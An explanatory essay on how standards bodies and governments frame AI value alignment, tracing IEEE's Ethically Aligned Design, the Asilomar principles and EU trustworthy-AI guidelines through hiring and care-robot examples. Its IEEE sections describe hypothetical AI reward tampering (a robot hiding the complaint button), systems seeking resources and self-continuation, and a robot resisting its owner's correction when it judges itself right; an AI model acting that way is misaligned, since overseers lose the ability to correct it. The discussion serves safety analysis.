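# How AI ethics guidelines from standards bodies and governments frame value alignment

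## What value alignment is, and who writes AI ethics guidelines

Value alignment is the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the worry behind it in 1960, when he warned that people who hand a task to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Researchers took up the word "alignment" in the 2010s, mostly in technical work on how to build and train AI systems. During those years, engineers' associations, standards bodies, governments and international organisations began to publish their own lists of what AI should respect, such as safety, fairness and human control. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) put the number of such guidelines in the hundreds and complain that they too often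 describe values in vague language, which leaves developers to interpret them.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides the problem into a technical part and a normative part. The technical part is how to encode values in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values to encode, and who has the right to choose them. Gabriel doubts that engineers can finish the technical part first and add the values later, once society has settled on some. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. That suits moral theories that add up the good and maximise it, but it suits rights much less well, since a right rules out doing certain things to a person however large the total gain. Gabriel offers this as a possibility, without proof, but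 it matters for ethics guidelines because many of them consist largely of rights and prohibitions.

### Aligned with what?

Suppose a recruiter with 300 applications for a job on a software team asks an AI assistant for the twenty applicants who look most like the company's best engineers. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could align with, and each would probably produce a different shortlist here.

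- **Instructions.** The assistant does what she says. It finds that the best engineers came from the same two universities and returns twenty more graduates of those universities. Gabriel's real-life case is a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.
- **Expressed intentions.** The assistant does what she means, which is to find people who will be good at the job. This takes a lot of background knowledge about language and about workplaces. The intention may also be a bad one: she may mean to keep out anyone over fifty.
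- **Revealed preferences.** The assistant studies what she does. If she has mostly interviewed men in their twenties, it sends her more of them. One difficulty is that many different preferences fit the same record of choices. Perhaps she likes young men, or perhaps those applicants happened to have a skill she needed. Gabriel adds that people have preferences that harm themselves or others, and that people who have had few chances learn to want less.
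- **Ideal preferences.** The assistant does what she would want if she were rational and well informed, for instance if she knew that the two universities predicted nothing about performance. That removes her mistakes and leaves any malice where it was.
- **Interests.** The assistant does what is objectively good for her, presumably a capable colleague and no lawsuit. But 300 other people have an interest in the same job, and hers gives no guidance on how to weigh theirs.
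- **Values.** The assistant does what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". It might refuse to screen by age, rank people on evidence of skill, and give reasons that a rejected applicant could contest.

Gabriel favours the last of these, in the form of principles, because principles can combine the others. For example, the assistant could follow the recruiter's directions within limits that protect everyone else. Since reasonable people disagree about morality, Gabriel thinks the task is to find a fair way of choosing principles they can all accept, with human rights as one candidate. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) calls Gabriel's definition of values hard to put into practice. It proposes a narrower definition, under which values are the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that only serve some further end, so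 one could at least ask the recruiter which criteria she used last time.

Much of the disagreement is about whose interests should count. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) observes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user. When employers use AI in hiring, for example, job applicants have the most at stake but never use the tool themselves.

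Some researchers deliberately set that issue aside and focus on intent alignment, the narrower aim that a system does what its developer or user meant it to do. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Paul Christiano, who worked on early methods for training language models with human feedback, described an aligned AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". Because this definition only requires trying, an assistant that misjudges an applicant out of ignorance still counts as aligned. So does one that faithfully helps a bigoted recruiter, which means that a system can have perfect intent alignment and still breach most of the ethics guidelines in print. The definition is nevertheless useful because it isolates a problem that engineers can work on without first settling moral philosophy.

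### Researchers have no agreed definition either

One might expect the technical literature to be tidier than the policy documents. Two recent reviews suggest otherwise.

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, took four widely cited papers on training language models and other AI systems, collected 576 papers that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt with values in more than a passing way. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% let preferences stand in for values, and 91% named no particular group of people whose values the system should follow. The first figure is rough, since pairs of annotators agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value. The second is partly a result of the selection method, because all four starting papers train systems on people's preferences between outputs or behaviours, and papers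 that cite them will tend to focus on preferences too. The third figure is harder to explain away. Smart and colleagues quote a rare candid passage from a paper in which OpenAI acknowledged that its training matched the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)".

McKinlay and colleagues reviewed 172 papers, mostly from computer science and published up to November 2023. Although their screening favoured papers that tried to define value alignment, they found the definitions "diverse and often shallow". Some papers treat alignment as matching a machine's mathematical objective to a person's, and at least one treats it as a matter of which norms to prefer. McKinlay and colleagues propose that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, which has to express abstract values in particular settings and manage conflicts between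 groups that hold different values. If they are right, nobody can declare a system permanently aligned, which makes certification difficult.

### Three questions to put to a guideline

Alignment is a relation between two things. From this, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) infer in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that anyone who uses the word should say what has to align and with what. They find three main pairs of answers to these questions in research.

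| What has to align | With what |
|---|---|
| Behaviour that researchers can measure locally | The developer's intentions |
| AI systems in use, with their social surroundings | A moral standard from outside |
| Whatever a future, far more capable system optimises for | Aims that do not involve taking control from people |

These aims can conflict. Training a model to invent fewer facts helps its users and the public, but Jha and colleagues point out that a researcher who fears an AI takeover may object, because the same training makes a possibly hostile system more competent.

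Ethics guidelines add candidates for the first column. In the hiring example, a guideline may require the engineer who built the assistant to meet a professional duty, or the company that uses it to follow certain procedures. It may instead apply to the system, meaning the assistant together with its ranking rules, the screen the recruiter sees and her power to overrule it. Or it may apply to the model, meaning the general-purpose language model underneath, which its maker also sells for thousands of other uses. It matters a great deal which of these a document addresses, because a company can keep perfect records of its reviews while the model inside its hiring tool marks down women's CVs.

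It is also hard to tell whether a system is aligned. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that bad results alone cannot show that a system is misaligned. A well-aligned assistant may recommend someone who turns out badly, while a misaligned one may do no harm for years. If nobody fixed the target in advance, almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards, and a claim of misalignment cannot be refuted. Großmann cites proofs that, even with a fixed target, no general procedure can certify alignment for every program and every input, and that a finite number of observations cannot generally settle whether a system is aligned. The person relying on a system also often has less information than the system about what it is doing. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats this information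 gap and badly specified objectives as the two sources of misalignment.

Großmann grants that the proofs concern the worst case. A company can still count its tool's decisions to find out whether it passed over women last quarter. We can therefore ask three questions about each document: who or what has to align, with what, and how could anyone tell?

### Fairness, from a value to a test

Before anyone can count, somebody has to turn a value into something countable. With fairness in hiring, the steps might look like this:

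1. The value is fairness itself, the conviction that people with equal claims deserve equal treatment. It contains no instruction.
2. A principle makes a general demand on AI without saying how to meet it: "AI systems should not discriminate unfairly."
3. A norm tells someone to act in a defined way in a defined context: "When ranking applicants, give no weight to sex or age, or to details that reveal them, such as year of graduation." The IEEE, a large association of engineers, draws the same line between norms and the values they serve.
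4. A testable requirement adds a measure, a threshold and a set of data: "In each quarter, the share of women whom the assistant puts forward must be at least four-fifths of the share of men."

Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply over the quarter, and the assistant puts forward 60 of the men (30%) and 21 of the women (21%). The women's rate is 0.7 times the men's, so the assistant falls short of the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. It would have passed with 24 women. The threshold is an old American rule of thumb used in adverse-impact analysis, which the National Law Review describes as a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ across groups.

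The norm and the requirement in this example are hard to satisfy together. An assistant can ignore sex and still fail the count, perhaps because it rewards unbroken employment and more of the women have taken time out to raise children. To pass, the company might have to adjust the ranking with sex in mind, which the norm forbids. For decades, American employment law has prohibited both treating someone worse on purpose because of a protected characteristic and using some neutral-looking practices that fall more harshly on one group. In 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that federal guidelines on the second kind of discrimination were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. Defenders of such guidelines reply that without a check on outcomes, an employer can exclude a group with a rule that never mentions it. Both sides appeal to fairness, so an engineer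 who tries to follow a document that requires only "fair" AI will have to choose between them.

### Who issues the documents, and with what force

The same principle can carry very different weight depending on who publishes it and how.

| Issuer | How a text gets approved | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE | Volunteers draft a standard; 75% of the votes cast must favour it, and then the IEEE's standards board decides | Voluntary, unless a law or contract invokes it |
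| ISO and IEC, the global standards bodies | National standards bodies vote; a draft needs two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Voluntary, unless a law or contract invokes it |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies | The European Commission can request a standard; committees draft it and national bodies vote | Voluntary, but if the EU lists it as a harmonised standard, a product that meets it gets a presumption of conformity with the law |
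| Expert groups | A government or international body appoints the members, who agree a text among themselves | None of its own; the appointing body may build policy or law on it |
| Governments | A ministry publishes guidance, a leader signs an order, or a legislature passes a law | Guidance binds nobody; an order binds the agencies under it; a law binds everyone it covers |
| OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies | Member governments agree on a recommendation | A political commitment, with no legal duty |
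| UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture | The General Conference of member states adopts a recommendation by majority vote | No legal duty to comply, though members must put it before their national authorities and report back |
| Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states | Governments negotiate a treaty, then sign and ratify it | Binds the states that ratify |

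Readers cannot tell a document's status from its publisher alone. The IEEE, for example, publishes committee reports that never go through a standards ballot, and readers easily mistake them for standards. A voluntary standard can still affect a company, because a public buyer can write it into a contract and a court can look to it when deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

The four-fifths rule shows how a guideline and a law can depend on each other. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which employers and federal agencies used for nearly 50 years to judge whether a hiring test had an unlawful effect. In December 2026 the agency that enforces US job-discrimination law approved a final rule rescinding its guidelines on selection procedures, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The legal duty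 comes from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) had warned employers that they could still be liable without the guidelines. An employer can therefore still lose in court over unequal results from an AI screening tool, but no longer has the agencies' threshold to check those results against beforehand.

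## Rules for robot makers and the IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design, 2010 to 2019

In September 2010 two British research councils, which fund engineering and the humanities, convened people from robotics, law, the arts and the social sciences to write rules for robots. The councils published five Principles of Robotics in 2011. The group wrote them for the people who design, build and use robots, because it held that only people can answer for what a robot does. It therefore thought Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which told robots not to injure people and to obey them, were wrong to address the robots themselves. Under the principles, people should treat robots as tools and products, make them safe and secure, and comply with existing law as far as practicable. They should not build robots mainly to harm people, except for national security, or exploit vulnerable users with a machine that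 seems to have feelings. It should also be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Makers and users must therefore align their conduct, mostly with the law, and a court can decide whether they did. This view assumes that the robot has no goals worth regulating. That was true of most robots in 2010, but the view offers little help with a machine that learns during use and does things its makers did not foresee.

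BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution published in 2016, turned similar concerns into a procedure. Robot manufacturers already listed the ways a machine could crush or burn someone, judged how likely and serious each was, and reduced the worst risks. BS 8611 asks them to do the same for ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy and over-dependence on the robot. For example, the maker of a care robot might note that a lonely resident could come to prefer it to visitors, and have it prompt her to ring her sister. Auditors cannot certify compliance because the document contains only guidance, but outsiders can ask to see a manufacturer's list of ethical hazards.

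In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, invited AI researchers and others to a conference at Asilomar in California. They discussed a draft list of principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. Under the tenth, "Value Alignment", designers of highly autonomous AI systems should build them so that their goals and behaviours "can be assured to align with human values ...". Unlike the British principles, this one sets a requirement for the machine itself, including its goals. But it doesn't specify whose values count or who has to give the assurance. The next principle, "Human Values", adds a reference to dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity. Neither principle describes a test, and if Großmann is right about the limits of certification, "assured" must have a weaker meaning here than it usually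 does.

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in a resolution in August 2018. The resolution expressed the legislature's opinion, but it did not require developers to follow the principles or assign anyone to check whether they did.

### The IEEE's report and its status

The IEEE made the decade's longest attempt to work out what alignment would involve. Its standards association launched a global initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems in April 2016, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). The initiative's first major product was *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), which more than a hundred people wrote in separate committees and released that December as "Version 1" for public discussion. Each committee listed issues in its field and made "candidate recommendations", which companies could take up or ignore. The initiative also proposed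 projects for IEEE standards, three of which had already begun, including the one that led to IEEE 7000 in 2021.

The report itself has never been a standard. In a summary of version 2, IEEE described the recommendations as committee members' opinions, not its own position. Computerworld's *IEEE launches ethical design guide for AI developers* reported that IEEE did not regard the document as a code of conduct. Even so, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), a study of AI ethics in industry, refers to "the EAD standard".

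Version 1 opens with the wish that AI should be "aligned to humans in terms of our moral values and ethical principles". Each committee wrote its own chapter, so the report gives two very different accounts of what this would take. The committee on embedding values wrote about robots and similar systems that have to fit into a community, while the committee on general AI wrote about far more capable systems that might pursue the wrong objective.

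### Why the IEEE committee embedded norms

The IEEE committee on embedding values started from the problem that nobody agrees on what values are, which makes it hard to imagine a part of a computer program that corresponds to dignity or fairness. Norms are easier to program, in the committee's view, because they are instructions, which a program can follow. A community's norms, taken together, probably reflect its values, so a machine that followed all of them would reflect those values too, even if no single component corresponded to dignity.

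The word "probably" matters because staff in a nursing home may sincerely believe in the dignity of residents and still talk over their heads, and a robot that learned the norm from them would do the same. Existing norms also may not cover new situations. Staff knock before entering a bedroom, perhaps to protect privacy or just out of politeness. A robot with a heat sensor can tell through a closed door whether someone is in bed. The norm about knocking does not cover this, and extending it sensibly requires knowing which value it served.

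The committee also considered a single set of norms for all machines unrealistic. Laws are written down, but people express most social and moral norms through behaviour, language and customs, and these differ between families as well as between nations. Norms also depend on the machine's job, so a self-driving car needs different ones from a hospital robot. The committee wanted researchers from several disciplines to study particular communities and tasks and document their findings for designers.

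Gabriel looks for principles that everyone could accept, whereas the committee wants to use fieldwork to discover what AI should be aligned with. One advantage of fieldwork is that people can find and correct its mistakes. But a community can have bad norms. Other committees in the same report started from human rights, but in 2016 the norm committee did not explain what a designer should do when local norms and human rights conflict.

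### A care robot, step by step

The committee set out three steps, which it expected designers to repeat: identify the norms of a specific community, implement them in the system, and evaluate whether the norms of the people and the machine fit together. Care robots come up several times in the report. A manufacturer might, for example, want to place one in a nursing home to fetch things, remind residents about medicines and call a nurse when someone falls.

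To identify the norms, researchers would watch the staff at work and interview residents, relatives and nurses. They would need to take particular trouble over residents with dementia, who cannot fill in a questionnaire, because the committee asked for special attention to vulnerable and under-represented people. It counted as vulnerable anyone whom the machine itself puts in a weak position, such as a factory worker beside a 400-pound robot, and a resident whom a robot helps out of bed would surely qualify. Three of the norms might run through the steps like this:

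| Norm in the home | What engineers have to add | How a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Knock and wait before entering a bedroom | A waiting time, say ten seconds, and an exception when a fall alarm goes off | Send the robot to 200 doors and count early entries |
| Do not discuss a resident's health in front of visitors | A way to recognise visitors and health topics | Have actors pose as visitors and ask about medicines |
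| Bring residents what they ask for | Exceptions, such as another resident's pills | Request allowed and forbidden items in many different wordings |

Suppose a resident with a drinking problem asks the robot for a whisky. The norm of bringing people what they want conflicts with the norm of not harming them, and perhaps with the doctor's orders. The committee used the term "moral overload" for a system that faces many norms and values that may conflict. The term comes from a 2012 article by the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven and colleagues. The committee pointed designers to an Open Roboethics initiative poll on this case, in which respondents' answers depended on who owned the robot.

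The committee advised designers to resolve such conflicts in favour of the values that the larger groups of stakeholders share, even against the wishes of the designer, the manufacturer or the client. The client here is the owner of the home, who may want the robot to refuse all alcohol for fear of a lawsuit. The committee also said that designers should write down the order of priority and the reasons for it. Because priorities vary with the situation and over time, it added, the system may have to ask its users or learn from their responses.

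Favouring the larger group is hard to reconcile with the committee's own concern for vulnerable people. If thirty relatives and staff want the robot to report every drink and twelve residents do not, the residents lose some privacy in their own bedrooms. The committee suggested settling differences with the "Common Good Principle", which it took from an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, but did not explain how to apply it to a case like the whisky. The advice to write down the reasons is more robust, because a daughter or a regulator who disagrees with the ranking can read them and object.

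Version 1 offered little guidance on implementation beyond recommending more research. Engineers can work from the top down, by writing norms as explicit rules against which the robot checks each possible action, or from the bottom up, by letting it learn from experience roughly as a child does. A top-down robot would refuse to serve the whisky if the resident's file says "no alcohol", but its rules may not cover a rum-filled chocolate. A bottom-up robot may have learned to serve alcohol from a nurse who quietly pours everyone a glass at Christmas.

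Evaluation has to begin before the robot goes into wide use and continue for as long as it operates. The committee favoured test areas where community members can try the robot safely, and cited Japan's Tokku zones, where robots are allowed in public. It proposed measuring, among other things, whether people approve of the robot, trust it and benefit from it. It also proposed adversarial tests, which try to make the robot fail.

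Approval and trust are weak evidence that a robot is well aligned, though. The resident would presumably approve of a robot that brings whisky. The committee cited an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues in which all 26 participants followed a robot during a simulated emergency, although half of them had just watched it navigate badly. People who trust a bad guide will also rate a badly aligned care robot highly. Elsewhere, the committee asked for a "correct level of trust", which machines should encourage by signalling uncertainty.

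### Compatibility, and a minimum level set by regulators

The IEEE committee doubted that evaluators should judge a robot by whether it behaves as people expect each other to behave. People have norms about showing emotion that make little sense for a machine without emotions. They may also expect a machine to destroy itself to save a human being, which they do not normally expect of a nurse. The committee therefore wrote that "the goal of compatibility may be preferred over that of alignment", because "alignment" suggests that the norms for robots and for people should be similar.

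In the nursing home, a resident may not mind a nurse seeing her undressed but object strongly to a robot with a camera. A tester who only compared the robot's conduct with the nurse's would miss this, so the researchers would also have to ask what people want from a robot in particular. The committee did not keep to its own distinction, since on the next page it describes compatibility between machine norms and human norms as "so-called value alignment or compliance". Even so, the need to ask what people want from a robot applies to any method that trains a machine to copy human conduct.

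The committee admitted that even the designers of a machine-learning system could not guarantee its value alignment, and that there was no agreed method for certifying it. It recommended that developers document changes to their systems, ideally with a recorder like those in aircraft. The chapter's boldest proposal was that regulators, together with users, developers and designers, define "a minimum level of value alignment and compliance", which a third party could check before anyone deployed the system. The committee also said that the criteria for calling a system trustworthy should be stricter the more vulnerable its users are.

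This would make value alignment a condition of entry to the market, roughly as crash tests are for cars, and few guidelines of the period went so far. It is hard to reconcile with the rest of the chapter, because if norms differ from one home to the next, a regulator cannot write a single test for all of them. The regulator could instead require, for instance, that a robot respect the locally documented norms in 99% of trials. But a robot could then pass in a home whose norms are bad, and the 1% of trials it failed might all involve giving the wrong medicine. The regulator would probably need a short list of things no care robot may do anywhere, which would be a small set of universal norms, supplemented by local ones. The committee did not take the proposal that far.

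### The chapter on general and superintelligent AI

The second account of alignment comes from a committee whose chairs included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studied the risks of superintelligent AI. The committee's seven-page chapter in version 1 of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design draws heavily on technical safety research of the time. The committee expected that future AI might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

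Its main worry is a misspecified objective. Engineers give a system an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. If they state it incorrectly or imprecisely, a capable system may pursue it in ways that nobody wanted. The committee took its examples of how this and related faults might show themselves from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, and they translate easily to the nursing home:

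- A system may try to take control of the signal that rewards it. A robot that earns its reward when few residents complain could move the complaint button out of reach.
- It may fail when conditions differ from those in training. A robot that learned during the day may behave strangely in a power cut at night.
- It may explore dangerously, for instance by finding out what happens when it skips someone's heart pills.

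The committee also reported an argument by the researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a sufficiently capable system will do better at almost any objective if it acquires resources and keeps itself running. It is therefore likely to pursue both unless the objective discourages them.

The committee therefore advised developers to make systems "corrigible", a term from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system assists its operators, or at least does not resist them, when they shut it down or modify it. The committee added that a system should be "safe by design", so that the other precautions are unnecessary if everything goes to plan. A system does not meet this standard if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and fails to do so only because engineers have restricted its actions. Restrictions, monitors and tripwires should serve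 as a backup.

The committee thought some kinds of AI would be much easier to align than others, and that developers might find it hard to switch late in a project. It compared this choice to one made by the designers of the C programming language, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This saved memory but left programs open to a type of attack that was still among the most common and damaging decades later. The committee expected real AI systems to fall between perfectly understandable systems and the products of brute-force search. Its example of the latter was the human brain, which evolution built and which nobody could easily modify to be trustworthy with unchecked power. Today's large language models, which developers train through billions of small automatic adjustments, are closer to the products of brute-force search, the extreme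 that worried the committee.

It is weaker on how to tell whether a system is aligned than on describing the problem. It asked for tools that let people understand a system's reasoning and for secure environments in which to test it. It said organisations should set up review boards of impartial experts from the start of a project, and agree in advance on events that trigger a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations, rapidly improving itself or resisting correction. It also said researchers should share safety findings openly and be able to report bad practice without fear of retribution. These measures would help people notice trouble, but they don't set a level of alignment that a system must reach, which the norm committee wanted regulators to do.

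The two chapters differ more deeply over whom the system should align with. The committee on general AI wrote of systems that are easy or hard to align "with the interests of the operators", and a corrigible system defers to them. The norm committee put the community first, if necessary against the manufacturer and the client. If the owner of the nursing home told the robot to stop reporting bedsores to relatives, a robot that was only corrigible would comply, while one that followed the community's norms would refuse. If the owner then tried to change its settings, the second robot would have a reason to resist. A machine that acted on this reason would resist correction whenever it believed it was right, which is what the committee on general AI feared.

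A robot could combine the two approaches by declining bad instructions but never resisting being switched off or altered. Its owner could still alter it to make it comply, so outsiders would have to monitor the owner. The committee on general AI saw part of this problem, since it wanted designs whose good outcomes depend as little as possible on the operators' virtue. It also asked researchers to adopt Bostrom's norm that superintelligence should serve all humanity and widely shared ethical ideals. Bostrom calls this the "common good principle", a phrase the report also uses for an unrelated idea. The committee's chapter gives no method for identifying the widely shared ideals, and the chapter on norms says little about a machine that meets its objective in unintended ways, so each chapter would have needed the other to fill its gap.

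### Version 2 and its critics

IEEE says the initiative received more than 200 pages of public comments on version 1. The initiative released version 2 in December 2017, and about 250 people had worked on that version, according to Computerworld. Version 2 kept both chapters, and comments on it show that the norm chapter now had passages on fail-safes and on explanations that users can understand.

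The comments IEEE published in *EADv2 Feedback* include some basic objections. Karen Rivoire, a human-resources executive, asked whether the aim should be to put norms into machines or to make everyone on a design team think about the consequences of their work. The second aim is close to the position of the British Principles of Robotics. Ross Nippoldt, a software tester, argued that industries that regulate themselves always fail, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased outside checks.

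Emil Vlad, an engineer, wanted AI to be as morally neutral as a knife. Suppliers would deliver highly configurable systems with a manual, and users would load their own ethical values as parameters. This would accommodate cultural differences, but it would also move most of the responsibility from the supplier to the user. Unlike a knife, however, a care robot chooses whom to attend to first. Factory settings would also matter a great deal, since many buyers would never change them. Vlad argued more convincingly that machines that can cause accidents by stopping, such as an aircraft's flight-management system, need fail-safes that let them carry on safely in a reduced mode. The same applies to a robot halfway through lifting a resident out of the bath.

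### The First Edition

The third and longest version, IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, First Edition, followed in 2019. *Robot Accident Investigation* counts more than 150 issues and recommendations in it and describes it as both a manifesto and a roadmap. Version 1 had four general principles, on human rights, responsibility, transparency, and education about misuse. The First Edition has eight:

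1. **Human rights.** Systems should respect, promote and protect internationally recognised human rights.
2. **Well-being.** Creators should treat an increase in human well-being as a primary measure of success.
3. **Data agency.** People should be able to access and securely share their data, and keep control over their identity.
4. **Effectiveness.** Creators and operators should provide evidence that a system works and suits its purpose.
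5. **Transparency.** It should always be possible to discover the basis of a decision.
6. **Accountability.** There should be an unambiguous rationale for every decision.
7. **Awareness of misuse.** Creators should guard against all potential misuses and risks.
8. **Competence.** Creators should specify the knowledge and skill that safe operation requires, and operators should have them.

Value alignment is not among the eight general principles of Ethically Aligned Design, although the introduction states that AI's full benefits depend on its alignment with society's "defined values and ethical principles." Most of the principles put duties on creators and operators, as the British rules of 2010 did. Effectiveness and competence are the easiest to audit, because an auditor can ask for trial results or training records. The principles on transparency and accountability are so absolute that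 a system built on a large neural network could hardly satisfy them, and the norm committee conceded in the same volume that some algorithms are too complex for a common-sense explanation.

That committee had largely rewritten its chapter for IEEE's 2019 text, which names a nursing home as an example of a narrowly defined community and addresses the worry about bad norms more directly. Universal human rights now limit which norms designers may implement. A patient can decide how often a care robot checks on them, because this affects nobody else, but cannot have it use derogatory language about a social group, because the wider community's norms override the individual's. If the community itself is racist or sexist, it may "have to be persuaded" to accept a machine that follows international law or humanitarian principles. The committee thought this might require new democratic processes,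 but did not describe them.

The new text also treats norms as changeable. A robot should compare people's behaviour with what its current norms predict, ask for guidance when it is too unsure which norm applies, and respond to instruction and complaints. Before it adopts a new norm, the robot or its designer should consult users and community representatives. This consultation would stop our robot from concluding, after observing a lax night shift, that nobody needs to knock after midnight.

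The committee now made recommendations on implementation beyond calling for more research. It explained that a norm such as "do not stand too close to people" needs a number before a machine can follow it, and that engineers can later adjust the number without giving up the norm. It also described hybrid designs, including one in which a learning system proposes an action and a separate "gateway" with explicit rules checks it before the machine acts. The committee said designers should choose a few strict laws that the machine must never break, and that the gateway should limit the machine's activities or safely disable it if it breaks one. For the care robot, one such law might be that it never hands over medicine without a nurse's approval. The robot could then learn the rest of its behaviour, and the consequences of learning something wrong would be less serious.

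The committee also became more exact about evidence. It referred readers to BS 8611 for general criteria, but noted that these do not fully cover a machine that has norms of its own. The strongest evaluation proves mathematically that a system will always meet a requirement, which is possible only if the evaluator can see how the system decides. A weaker evaluation shows only how the system behaved in a sample of scenarios, which may include a "red team" trying to make it break its norms. Evaluators should state which kind they used and limit their confidence accordingly. In the nursing home, engineers might prove that the gateway blocks every unapproved handover of medicine, but they could only test a sample of situations to see whether the robot is discreet in front of visitors. The distinction also matters when reading later certificates of "aligned" or "trustworthy" AI.

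By 2019 the committee had dropped its statement that compatibility might be a better goal than alignment, though it kept the substance by telling evaluators to use the norms that people apply to machines. More importantly, it had dropped the proposal for a minimum level of value alignment. It still opposed using experimental systems outside the laboratory before they met certain criteria, but it no longer asked regulators to set a threshold. It listed regulators only as one of several possible evaluators, alongside testing agencies and certification bodies. The First Edition calls for robots that others can check, but it does not require anyone to check them before they go on sale.

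### The missing chapter

The First Edition has no chapter on general and superintelligent AI. IEEE explains in the acknowledgements that the initiative could not include this chapter, or those on autonomous weapons and extended reality, "for timing reasons". The chapters could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere once they had completed their review and IEEE had accepted them. Nothing in the wording suggests a dispute, and Bourgon is also listed as a contributor to the norm chapter, so the omission is weak evidence that the initiative had turned against the subject.

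There is no sign that the chapter was ever published in finished form, and the text in version 2 seems to be the last. The initiative has since restarted as "2.0", following a 2023 decision by its executive committee. On its page for the new phase, IEEE announces a report on AI governance with a "Safety First Principle", a community of "AI Safety Champions" and a look at possible standards for large language models. It mentions neither the missing chapter nor corrigibility. A finished text may still exist unpublished, or parts of it may have been published under another title.

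The version that IEEE offered as a reference for technologists and policymakers omitted the chapter whose central concern was a system with its own incentive to bypass a fail-safe. The norm chapter calls for fail-safes that are reliable, secure against intruders and unable to change their own settings while running. These measures protect against error and outside attack, but they do not address a system with such an incentive. Governments returned to questions of control and intent in 2023.

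## The European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI, 2018 to 2020, and what the AI Act kept

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI. Its 52 members came from companies, universities, consumer organisations and other bodies, and the Commission asked them for ethics guidelines, then for recommendations on policy and investment. The group released its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) that December. The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the Commission's page on the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group presented the final version on 8 April 2019. The guidelines express the group's opinion and are not legally binding, but lawmakers drew on them for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI.

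The group counted AI as trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. It assumed compliance with existing law and wrote about the other two. In *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework*, its comments on the draft, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch had asked whether the AI was supposed to be trustworthy, or the people behind it, or both. The final version applies the term to both the system and everyone who builds, sells or runs it. In an op-ed that April, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the group, still called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can deserve trust.

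### From rights to principles to requirements

The IEEE's norm committee wanted researchers to find out what a community's norms are. The EU group instead started from texts that governments had already ratified, namely the EU treaties, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights law. It drew four ethical principles from the rights in these texts and turned the principles into seven requirements.

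| Principle | Main rights behind it | Requirements it mostly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for human autonomy | Dignity, liberty | Human agency and oversight |
| Prevention of harm | Physical and mental integrity | Technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance |
| Fairness | Non-discrimination, solidarity | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability |
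| Explicability | Access to a court and a fair hearing | Transparency, which includes explainability |

The right-hand column does not follow logically from the middle one. The draft also shows that the principles have a second source. It lists five of them, including "do good", which the group later dropped, and credits them to AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. That project had compared six earlier sets of principles, including Asilomar's and the IEEE's, and found that most fitted four principles from a standard textbook of medical ethics. It added explicability as a fifth. The group therefore took its principles largely from existing work and then matched them to rights. They may still be good principles, but their origins are less purely legal than the table suggests.

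Even so, the target of alignment here is a body of law, which has advantages. Courts have spent decades deciding what equal treatment and privacy require, so a designer unsure what "fairness" means can at least look up cases. Elected governments agreed to the texts, which partly meets Gabriel's demand for a fair way of choosing principles. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and national governments when they apply EU law, so the group was asking private companies to respect some rights that people could not enforce against them directly. Rights also conflict, and courts usually resolve such conflicts afterwards, one case at a time, whereas an engineer has to choose a setting beforehand for every applicant.

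The four demands below turn up in nearly every later document, so it is worth going through what the group made of each.

### Human oversight

The group described three arrangements for keeping people in control. In the case of the recruiter with 300 applications, they would look like this:

- **Human in the loop.** A person can intervene in every decision the system makes. The recruiter approves or changes each applicant's ranking. The group remarked that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
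- **Human on the loop.** A person can intervene while engineers design the system and monitors it once it is running. The recruiter lets the assistant rank applicants and watches the overall results for anything odd.
- **Human in command.** A person oversees the system's activity as a whole, including its social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it. The head of personnel may decide not to use the assistant for senior posts, or not to use it at all.

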